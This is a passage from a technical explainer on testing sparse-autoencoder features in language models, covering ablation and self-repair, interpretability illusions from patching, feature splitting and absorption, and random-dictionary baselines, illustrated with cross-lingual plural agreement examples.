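Deleting S lowers m only when the two nouns differ in number, and by about as much for singular verbs as for plural ones. The model therefore uses S for agreement, but S isn't a plural feature. If m had dropped in both plural sentences and neither singular one, S would more likely be promoting plural verb forms, which a feature close to the output could do after earlier layers had determined the verb's number.

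The probe may also miss a feature that matters on only one word, or information that the model encodes nonlinearly. The researcher can train linear and nonlinear probes on the subject noun alone, and again on the last token before the verb. If any of these probes loses accuracy when S is deleted, S carries information about number that the original probe missed.

### Neither changes

If deleting P has no effect, P may be irrelevant, or another feature may be able to replace it. Suppose the features P and R both fire on "boys", and the later layers promote "play" if at least one is active. Deleting either leaves m at 3, but deleting both lowers it to 0. Probe accuracy can also stay the same when P is deleted, because R alone may keep the probe's logit above zero even though the logit has dropped.

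Testing every pair among 32 features takes 496 runs per sentence, and a concept may have more than one backup. Deleting the whole set and then restoring one feature at a time takes fewer runs. If restoring P alone brings m back to 3, P is sufficient in that sentence, even though deleting it alone had no effect.

With redundancy, the replacement exists before the deletion, while in self-repair, later parts of the model respond to the deletion itself. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in language models recalling facts. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which might teach it to cope with missing parts.

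*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, on text from across the models' training data. The repair was incomplete and noisy, and its size varied from head to head. One cause is that certain neurons in later layers erase part of what earlier components write, so they have less to erase when an earlier component is removed.

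For example, suppose P adds 2 to m and later neurons normally take away 60% of that, leaving 0.8. Deleting P lowers m by only 0.8, so the researcher underestimates what P contributes by more than half. The same drop of 0.8 could have a different cause: a backup that stays inactive until P falls below half its normal strength and then adds 1.2. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a single deletion can't tell a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. Deleting P by degrees can:

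| Share of P remaining | Drop in m with proportional erasure | Drop in m with a backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Another test is to hold the suspected later components at their original values while deleting P. If m then drops further than before, those components had been compensating.

Self-repair in later layers can't restore the accuracy of a probe at the edited layer. If the probe relies on P and only later layers compensate for the edit, the probe loses accuracy but the output stays the same. If neither the probe's accuracy nor the output changes, either P contributes little to the probe's decision or other features at that layer provide the same information.

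Researchers don't yet know how much self-repair affects grammatical features. McGrath and colleagues and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* ablated whole layers or heads, not SAE features. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the usual way of measuring self-repair becomes less accurate further from the output, which is why all the compensating components found so far are in late layers. Compensation soon after layer 16 could easily go unnoticed.

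### Both change, but by a different route

The strongest evidence that the model uses the feature is a change in both the probe result and the model's output, but even this can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention can produce the expected output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the argument with activations of three numbers.

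Let A be a sentence with a plural subject and B the same sentence with a singular one. Their activations are h_A = (2, 0, 1) and h_B = (0, 0, 0). The later layers compute h₂ + h₃, which we can read as the preference for a plural verb. It is 1 for A and 0 for B. The three coordinates have different roles:

- h₁ differs between the sentences, but the later layers ignore it.
- h₂ can affect the output, but it is zero in both sentences, so it is dormant.
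- h₃ differs between the sentences and produces the difference in output.

The researcher then patches B along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, replacing B's value along v with A's and leaving everything else unchanged. A's value is (2 + 0)/√2 = √2 and B's is 0, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1, 0) to h_B. The new activation is (1, 1, 0), and the output is 1 + 0 = 1, the same as for the plural sentence. But h₃, which normally carries the difference, is still 0. The patch produced this output by using the information about grammatical number in h₁ to change h₂.

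| Copied from A into B | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| the value along v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| h₃ only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Ablation doesn't expose the problem. Removing √2 × v from h_A gives (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. A feature with direction v would fire on the plural sentence but not the singular one. It would pass both the steering and ablation tests, and deleting it could also lower the accuracy of a probe that reads h₁. Copying h₁ and h₂ separately would reveal the problem, because neither has any effect alone.

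An SAE is less likely to learn such a direction than a method that searches for directions with a large effect on the output. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, and h₂ never varies in the example. Still, an SAE could learn both v and u = (1, −1, 0)/√2. When both fire at strength √2, they add up to (2, 0, 0) and their h₂ components cancel. Deleting only one would change h₂.

Makelov and colleagues also found evidence in GPT-2 Small, a real language model. They used texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names, patched between texts with opposite orders, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared.

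Makelov and colleagues first searched inside an MLP sublayer, a part of the network that processes each token separately. Patching one direction there removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, although patching the whole sublayer slightly strengthened that preference. The effect fell to 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the sublayer's output weights map to zero. These weights reduce 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. After a similar correction, it still removed 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is less prone to the problem. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs there.

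### The dispute over the example

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that these cases are illusions. Several of these researchers had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that such directions reflect how a network spreads information over many neurons, and that interpretability methods should find them.

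Wu and colleagues' main argument uses the toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, which has hidden values (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the obviously faithful direction, but part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. When Wu and colleagues removed this part and patched along the remaining (0, 0.4, 0.2), only 20% of the effect survived. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject h₃, which it was supposed to accept.

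The 20% figure depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the direction they patched. The formula that Makelov and colleagues give requires a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling it would make the apparent illusion larger, but it would do the opposite, because the patch then produces 5, the full effect. Even so, the misleading direction would also pass the test. The output is a single number that responds to only one direction, and the misleading direction reduces to that same direction. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test can separate faithful directions from misleading ones.

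Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between misleading and faithful directions is artificial in their toy network, because rotating the network's coordinates makes the misleading direction the faithful one. They argue that the distinction isn't artificial in a real transformer, because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP sublayer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a second measure, which tracks shifts even when the answer stays the same, can reach about 50% when the probability of the correct name moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one decision, so a consistent shift matters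 even if it seldom changes the answer.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that activations edited or reconstructed by three common methods, including SAEs, differed from natural ones. Even combining two natural activations can give one that the model could not naturally produce. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the circle, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it.

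Grant and colleagues consider some of these differences harmless, such as those in directions that later layers ignore. Others activate hidden pathways or change behaviour in contexts that the experiment doesn't test. Which differences matter depends on the claim. The pathway is unimportant if someone claims only that raising P makes a model write plural verbs, but an edit that works through a dormant pathway is misleading as evidence that the model normally uses P for agreement.

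A researcher can check the route by comparing three runs: the singular sentence, the plural sentence, and the singular sentence with P raised to its value in the plural one. If the model uses P, raising it should change many of the same attention heads and later features that the plural sentence changes. In the three-number example, the real plural changes h₃ but the patch changes h₂, so the patch fails this check even though the outputs match.

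### What each outcome supports

When both measurements change, the result supports the use claim for the tested language and task, provided that the edited model remains fluent and the route matches. When only the output changes, the model relies on the feature for something, but the researcher still has to show that it relies on the feature for number. When only the probe changes, the result doesn't support a use claim, and it counts against one only after the researcher has looked for backups. When neither changes, the test neither supports nor refutes the use claim.

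An invariance claim holds only if the feature produces the same outcome in every language, with effects of similar size and through the same mechanism. Suppose deleting P lowers m by 2 in both English and Turkish, but P makes the subject easier to find in English and directly promotes plural endings in Turkish. The invariance claim then fails because P plays a different role in each language, even though the drops are equal.

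Unequal drops are also evidence against invariance, but the inequality may come from outside P. If deleting P lowers m by 2 in English and 0.2 in Turkish, P may contribute equally in both languages while later layers compensate more in Turkish. Holding those layers at their values from before the deletion would test this. If the Turkish drop then rose to about 2, P's own contribution would be similar in the two languages, although the model would depend on it much less in Turkish.

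## Feature splitting and absorption

When another feature compensates for a deleted one, the cause may be the SAE rather than the language model. SAE training can split one concept into several features, and it can leave a general feature inactive wherever a narrower one fires. Both effects change which languages appear to share a feature, even though the language model stays the same.

### One concept, several features

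Splitting typically appears when researchers train a wider dictionary on the same activations and find several specific features in place of a general one. In their first-letter experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with two features for tokens that start with L: feature 7112 fires on lowercase *l* and feature 7657 on capital *L*. Such splits were more common in sparser dictionaries, where fewer features fire on each token. They do little harm if the researcher finds both features, but someone who found only 7112 would conclude that the dictionary misses every word starting with a capital *L*.

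A split doesn't have to match a distinction in the model's computation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which used artificial data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. For most of the sparsity penalties they tried, 1,000 randomly constructed features scored better on the SAE's training objective than the best possible pair. Makelov and colleagues also found that information about the position of a name in GPT-2 Small was spread over at least ten features, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts that had no obvious meaning in common. A "Turkish plural" feature in a wide dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model processes Turkish plurals separately.

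### A general feature with a gap

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still exists and looks correct on most examples. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with artificial 50-dimensional activations. They chose four perpendicular directions, A, B, C and D, and made each activation by adding up the ones present in that example. A was present in 25% of the examples and each of the others in 5%. They trained an SAE with four features on 100 million examples.

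When the four directions occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each, and each feature fired exactly when its direction was present. The researchers then made B occur only together with A, still in 5% of the examples. The SAE now learned this:

| Example | Share of examples | Correct answer | What the SAE did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | 20% | feature A fires | feature A fires |
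| A with B | 5% | features A and B fire | only feature B fires |

Feature B's direction had become a mixture of A and B, so feature B could reconstruct both by itself. Feature A still had the right direction but no longer fired on a fifth of its cases.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all active features and averages the total over the examples. Firing both features gives a penalty of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. The mixture A + B has length √2, so a single feature with a direction of length one needs a strength of 1.41 to reproduce it, which gives a penalty of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27. Both solutions reconstruct every example perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove a version in which directions can have any length, and the penalty falls to 0.25. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof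 considers only one family of solutions, so it doesn't show that the best solution overall involves absorption, although the toy SAE did learn a solution that does.

The Gated SAE that Brinkmann and colleagues used reduces the shrinkage of feature activations, but its training still penalises the values that determine which features fire, so the same incentive applies to it.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of A varied between examples, feature A fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical example that also contained B, and stopped firing when A's strength fell to 0.75. In another run, where B occasionally occurred without A, feature A fired at 0.67 when both were present. Counting how often a feature fires would not detect this weakening, and counting only activations above a minimum strength could make weakened activations look like failures to fire.

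### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a published dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although a probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085 fires on variants of "short" such as "SHORT".

The direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

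To test whether the model uses this, Shi and colleagues gave it examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an incomplete one for "short". They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. They reported that setting feature 1085 to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while setting any other feature to zero changed it by less than 0.5.

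To test whether feature 1085 mattered for some other reason, such as the meaning of the word, Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that lies along the S probe and ablated only the rest. The effect disappeared, so the model was relying on the spelling information in a feature that appears to stand for a single word.

Chanin and colleagues then estimated how common absorption is in hundreds of dictionaries. They counted a word as a case of absorption if the probe classified it correctly, all of the letter's main features were inactive on it, and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, dominated the ablation results. The average rate reached about 35% in some dictionaries and was higher in wider and sparser ones. They consider this an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and cases with several absorbing features. Shi and colleagues are more cautious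 because Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and did not estimate false positives.

The measurement also stops working after layer 17, where attention has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt. A similar test on plural nouns would have the same limit.

### What absorption could do to a plural feature

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of how features for grammatical concepts split by language as a dictionary widens, so the following example is hypothetical.

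Every German plural noun is plural, just as every "short" starts with S, so the conditions for absorption exist. Suppose a model adds the same direction p to all plural nouns, and a further direction g to German ones. An SAE could then learn a general feature P and a German feature G:

| Noun | What the model adds | What fires |
|---|---|---|
| *dogs* (English) | p | P |
| *köpekler* (Turkish) | p | P |
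| *Hunde* (German) | p + g | G, whose direction mixes p and g |

A frequent word such as *Leute* ("people") could get its own feature in the same way and leave a gap in G.

Here the model represents the plural with p in all three languages, but P has a recall of zero in German. If a researcher compares lists of top features, P appears for English and Turkish and G for German, so the model seems to represent the German plural separately. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn more generally that an inactive feature doesn't mean the information is absent. Brinkmann and colleagues found that most of their listed features matter for only a few languages. If some of those features resemble G, their counts understate how much the languages share.

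The result also depends on the width of the dictionary. A small one may have no room for G, so P fires in all three languages and passes every test of a sharing claim. In a dictionary four times as wide, G appears and P fails in German. Two papers reporting these results would seem to contradict each other about the model, although each would describe it correctly in terms of its own SAE.

Ablation would also mislead the researcher. Deleting P in a sentence about *die Hunde* ("the dogs") changes nothing, because P is already at zero. The researcher would correctly report that German agreement doesn't depend on the feature P, but would miss that it depends on the direction p. Ordinary splitting only weakens the test. If m, the model's preference for the correct verb, is 3 and four plural features contribute 0.5 each, deleting one lowers m to 2.5 and deleting all four lowers it to 1.

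Liu and Deng describe the same dilution in their measurements of each feature's effect. If several features share a role, each has only part of the effect, and all of them can fall below the threshold for having that role. They suggest this as a possible reason fewer features passed their tests in Llama-3.1-8B.

### When a dictionary is too small

Choosing a small dictionary to avoid splitting creates a different problem, called hedging. According to Shi and colleagues, an SAE with fewer features than there are concepts can lower its reconstruction error by merging concepts that tend to occur together. The merging gets worse as the dictionary gets smaller.

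A narrow dictionary might, for example, have one feature for both past tense and perfective aspect, where a wider one separates them. Allowing too few active features per token can also mix concepts in this way, and one study in the survey concludes that many commonly used dictionaries allow too few.

A sparse autoencoder with too few features could even learn a shared feature for concepts that the model represents separately. Suppose the model has separate plural directions for German and Turkish, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. A single feature halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each and captures 80% of the squared length of both. It would fire on plurals in both languages and reconstruct both directions fairly well.

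Shi and colleagues note that a merged feature can still describe the model accurately, because the model itself may merge concepts that occur together.

### Finding the missing pieces

The simplest check is to list the plural nouns on which P doesn't fire, grouped by language and by word. If P misses nearly all German plural nouns, a German-specific feature may be firing in P's place. If it misses a few frequent words in every language, features specific to those words are the more likely cause. The researcher can then check which features fire on the missed nouns.

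K-sparse probes can find the other parts of a split concept. Chanin and colleagues increased the number of features in the probe one at a time and treated a rise in F1 of more than 0.03 as a sign of splitting. For the letter L, the score jumped when they added a second feature, while for N it hardly changed. For a cross-lingual concept, the researcher should calculate F1 separately for each language, as in these invented figures:

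| Features in the probe | English F1 | Turkish F1 | German F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| P and G | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| P, G and the next best | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The jump occurs only in German, which suggests that the concept has split by language. This test easily misses absorption by features for single words. If one word makes up 2% of plural nouns, adding its feature might raise recall from 80% to 82%. With perfect precision, F1 then rises only from 0.89 to 0.90, a gain well below the threshold.

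Comparing directions alone can't establish that two features share p. If G mixes p and g in equal parts, and a Turkish feature does the same with p and its own direction, the two features have a cosine similarity of 0.5. But two unrelated plural representations could happen to have the same similarity. Low similarity doesn't rule out absorption either, as the 0.12 for "short" shows.

A mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder directions can be another clue to absorption. In the toy experiment, the decoder added direction A to the reconstruction for feature A, but the encoder computed the feature's strength from A minus B, so the feature stopped firing when B was present. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for this kind of mismatch, though they caution that it may have other causes.

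Their second ablation adapts well to comparisons across languages. The researcher trains a plural probe on English and Turkish only, removes the probe's direction from G, and ablates the remainder in German sentences. Suppose ablating all of G lowers m by 2 but ablating the remainder lowers it by only 0.1. The model then relies in German on a direction that also distinguishes plurals in English and Turkish. This would be good evidence of shared use, even though no single feature fires in all three languages, provided the probe has not picked up some other property, such as sentence length.

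The researcher should also ablate P, G and any word features together, and compare the result with that of ablating a random group of similar size and strength. If only ablating the whole group affects German agreement, the claim should be about the group.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the analysis with dictionaries of different widths and sparsity. Chanin and colleagues found that features in very sparse dictionaries tend to have high precision and low recall, while those in less sparse dictionaries tend to have low precision and high recall. No setting they tried eliminated absorption, so varying the settings shows how much a result depends on the dictionary but won't produce a correct dictionary.

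Studies of multilingual features have often used a single width, as Brinkmann and colleagues and Karne did. Karne acknowledges that other settings may give different results, and width may explain a difference between Karne's own two studies. In Gemma-3-27B, features for the same Serbian sentence in two alphabets overlapped by 0.65 with 65,536 features, and by 0.73 in the later study with 16,384. Features that split by script at the larger width would produce such a difference, but the sentences and layers also changed between the studies.

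### The languages in the training text

An SAE can only learn features for patterns that occur in its training data. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on mostly English text. They calculated its reconstruction score for each language as follows:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L is the model's average prediction error with its activations set to zero, replaced by the SAE's reconstructions, or left alone. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

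| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 0.93 |
| English | 0.93 |
| Indonesian | 0.92 |
| German | 0.90 |
| Dutch | 0.90 |
| Japanese | 0.88 |
| Finnish | 0.86 |
| Turkish | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.81 |

These scores make the reconstruction look better than it is, because they compare it with a model whose activations are set to zero, which predicts extremely badly. Suppose L is 2 for the original model and 12 for the zeroed one. A score of 0.93 then means that L rises to 2.7 and perplexity doubles, from about 7 to 15. At 0.81, L rises to 3.9 and perplexity to 49. In practice, both values of L differ by language, so the same score can correspond to a larger increase in L in one language than in another.

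The table covers only eight of the study's 23 languages, since Finnish isn't one of the 23. Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi and Russian are among the 15 without a score. A missing plural feature in one of these 15 could result from poor reconstruction, and *Language Defaults Before Content* points out that editing features cannot change the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. A study of shared features should therefore report reconstruction quality for every language it covers.

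English training text may also make features look more shared across languages than they are. In the toy calculation, absorption saves 0.59 times the share of examples that contain B. If German plural nouns make up one token in 100,000 of a mostly English collection but one in 200 of a multilingual one, the saving is 500 times as large in the multilingual collection. The English-trained SAE is therefore less likely to learn a German plural feature, so P may cover German by default. Training on more languages should improve the reconstruction of German, but it could also make the dictionary more likely to split by language.

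Tumurchuluun and colleagues chose multilingual training because they expected features from a mostly English SAE to be unstable in other languages. They trained on Wikipedia text in English, Spanish, French, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Chinese and Japanese. Only the first three are among the eight languages in their tense dataset. Reconstruction error was close to zero at every layer, whereas LLaMA Scope's error grew towards the output. Low error is useful for interventions, but it doesn't rule out absorption, since the toy SAE showed absorption despite reconstructing its inputs perfectly.

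*Multilingual Steering by Design* provides a cleaner comparison. For each of two models, it compares English-only and multilingual SAEs that have the same design and were each trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The multilingual SAEs steered the output language better, clearly in Gemma-2-9B and less clearly in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper doesn't test grammatical features, but running the same plural tests on both sets of SAEs would show whether multilingual training makes P split.

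### Other dictionaries for the same model

Even with the same data and width, a second training run gives a different dictionary. Feature 22860 is a position in one dictionary, and the same number in another would refer to something unrelated. Checking whether the feature reappears therefore means looking for one with nearly the same direction.

A survey by Shi and colleagues reports mostly reassuring evidence from Leask and colleagues, who trained two dictionaries of 3,072 features from different random starting values. For 94% of the features in one dictionary, the other had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At exactly 0.7, however, about half of a feature's squared length is not along its match's direction. The survey also describes a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which the features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction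 and prediction. Features that did not reappear mostly responded to rare surface forms, but as a group they occupied similar parts of the activation space in each run. A set of features may therefore be reproducible even if the individual features are not.

Leask and colleagues found evidence against the idea that SAE features are canonical, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be divided further. Adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced the smaller one's error by about 10%, so the smaller one was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 features from GPT-2. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four components for each. Chanin and colleagues mention an "Einstein" feature that breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

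The same method could show that separate features for German, Turkish and Arabic plurals all contain a common component. The languages would then share more than their separate features suggest. But Shi and colleagues note that this analysis uses only the dictionary's weights, so a researcher would still have to intervene on the common component to see whether the model uses it.

The training objective also matters. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* compares the features that are active when a model solves the same maths problem in two languages. With ordinary SAEs, the two languages shared 87–96% of these features in Gemma-3-4B but only 4–6% in Llama-3.2-3B. Part of this gap may come from the amount of training data. The Llama SAEs had to learn 12,288 features from an average of only about 46,000 activations per layer, compared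 with about 122,000 for Gemma.

The paper then trains a second set of SAEs with an added reward for similar features on the same problem in different languages. In Phi-3-mini, the share of features in common rose from 1–17% to 9–39%, although the language model hadn't changed. To test whether shared features have the same function in each language, the paper swaps their values between languages and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. The change per shared feature was smaller with the new SAEs at all 25 tested layers of the two Qwen models, but at none of the 16 in Gemma. Training an SAE this way can therefore increase the overlap between languages without making the shared features more interchangeable.

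### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested groups of features, from a small first group up to the full dictionary. Each group must reconstruct the activation as well as it can on its own. In the plural example, suppose the smallest group contains P but not G. If P stays inactive on *Hunde*, that group's squared error is 2, the full squared length of p + g. If P fires, the error is 1, so P has to fire on German plurals as well.

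Shi and colleagues describe SAEBench, a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries across seven designs. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction for every design but increased absorption for every design except the Matryoshka one.

The smallest groups in a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, so they may be prone to hedging. Nesting can also fail badly when the concepts have no hierarchy. In one artificial test with independent directions, an ordinary SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03%. Shi and colleagues add that nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, whether or not the model has one. If a general plural feature appears in the smallest group and fires in every language, the training method may have put it there, and only an output test in each language can show that the model uses it.

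## Baselines: what the sparse autoencoder adds

Suppose a single SAE feature sorts Turkish sentences into plural and not plural with 72% accuracy. Whether that is good depends on how well a partly random dictionary, or a much simpler method, does on the same sentences. Researchers can check this with two kinds of baseline. The first keeps the procedure but removes some of the learning from either the SAE or the language model. The second keeps the trained language model but replaces the SAE, for example with a probe on the raw activations.

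### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs alongside three versions with random parts:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights fix what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the directions.
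- With a soft-frozen decoder, the encoder learns freely and the directions can move a little. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The experiments used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the same model and layer number as Brinkmann and colleagues used. If high scores depend on learning the model's own concepts, the restricted versions should do much worse.

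The best restricted version scored close to the fully trained SAE on three common tests. In the interpretability test, a language model described each feature, and a second copy used the description to predict which texts activate it. The restricted version scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. In the second test, which classified texts using the single best feature, they scored 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. The third test, causal editing, tried to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The restricted version scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

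These figures don't all come from the same restricted version. The table shows results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
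| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder is almost as good as the trained SAE at probing but much worse at editing. The soft-frozen decoder is as good as the trained SAE at editing but worse at probing. No restricted version matches the trained SAE on everything. Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times. Across the three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three runs, a difference must be large or very consistent to be detected, so the other comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

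The editing score also has a high floor, because it averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit with no effect scores about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.53, while one frozen version that explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing still scored 0.485. The editing scores for that layer can't be used to tell a good dictionary from a useless one. The same is true of layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where all scores fall between 0.49 and 0.51, so only that model's layer 12 provides a real test of editing.

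### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known directions so they could check the learned features directly. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The SAEs had the correct number of features and average number of active features.

In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on every input, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. TopK's advantage did not appear on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the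 trained one.

The artificial directions occurred independently of each other, unlike grammatical concepts, so the percentages may not apply to language models. The bias toward frequent directions still adds to the concern that an SAE trained mostly on English text will lack features specific to Turkish plurals.

### How much a frozen dictionary can learn

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 times that starting point plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction. For example, if a feature starts at (1, 0) and the model represents the plural as (0, 1), training can move the feature to (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the plural direction. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random starting point is almost perpendicular to any given concept, so training can move nearly every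 feature about this far towards one.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given concept lies within the permitted range of any of their 73,728 features. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must do well by combining nearly random directions. The calculation rules out a feature having a similarity of 0.8 with the concept, but 0.6 could be enough for an edit, especially since the editing test can change many features at once.

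They also tried tighter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, the perpendicular part can be at most 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, still well above 0.5, and the one-feature probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64. Changes in the directions during training are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. But the encoder was trained in all of these versions, so a feature could still learn to fire on plural nouns while its direction stayed close to random.

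A frozen encoder is the right baseline for a claim about when a plural feature fires, because its features respond to random combinations of the model's neurons. A frozen decoder is the right baseline for a claim about how the feature affects the output, because its directions are random.

### What defenders of SAEs can reply

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Korznikov and colleagues. They consider one objection, that SAE features may be meaningful only in groups. With five features instead of one, the trained SAEs did 3.0% to 7.9% better than the best restricted version, a gap the researchers consider too small to support the objection. They describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

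An older experiment provides better evidence in favor of SAEs. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small's activations from sentences like the ones about Mary and John, and tried to edit which names the model had represented and in what order. SAEs with frozen random directions did much worse than ordinary ones, so a sufficiently specific editing test can detect what an SAE has learned.

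But SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on general web text did no better than the frozen SAEs trained on the task. The general SAEs are at a disadvantage here because a single dictionary has to cover all kinds of text. This is still the relevant comparison for cross-lingual grammar, because researchers have mostly searched for grammatical features in SAEs trained on general text.

### An untrained language model

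A stricter baseline randomizes the language model and trains the SAE normally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At the larger sizes, feature descriptions predicted activations about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. At the smallest size, they predicted activations clearly better for the trained model.

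The random models gave each token a fixed vector. When Heap and colleagues instead gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores dropped to about chance. A feature that fires on one particular word is easy to describe and needs only a consistent vector for that word. Features in the random models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens.

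Heap and colleagues' result suggests which features an untrained model could share across languages, although they did not compare languages. A feature for a comma, a digit or the name "Paris" can fire in every language whose text contains that token. If the tokenizer splits off the final *s* of both English *houses* and Spanish *casas*, a feature for that piece would fire on both plurals. Turkish *evler* and Arabic *buyūt* do not contain that piece, so an untrained model's features would have no shared token linking them to *houses*.

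Summed activations reflect sentence length even in a random model, so plural probes could rank some of the same features highly in many languages. A researcher could run the whole top-32 procedure on a randomized Llama-3-8B and subtract the resulting overlap from the published overlap. The difference would be a better estimate of how much the trained model shares across languages.

One of the random versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. In a multilingual model, *houses* and *casas* may already have similar embeddings, and random layers could preserve some of this similarity. If a plural feature were shared across languages with trained embeddings but not with random ones, the sharing would come from the embeddings, and the layers after them would not be needed to explain it.

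### Probes on the raw activations

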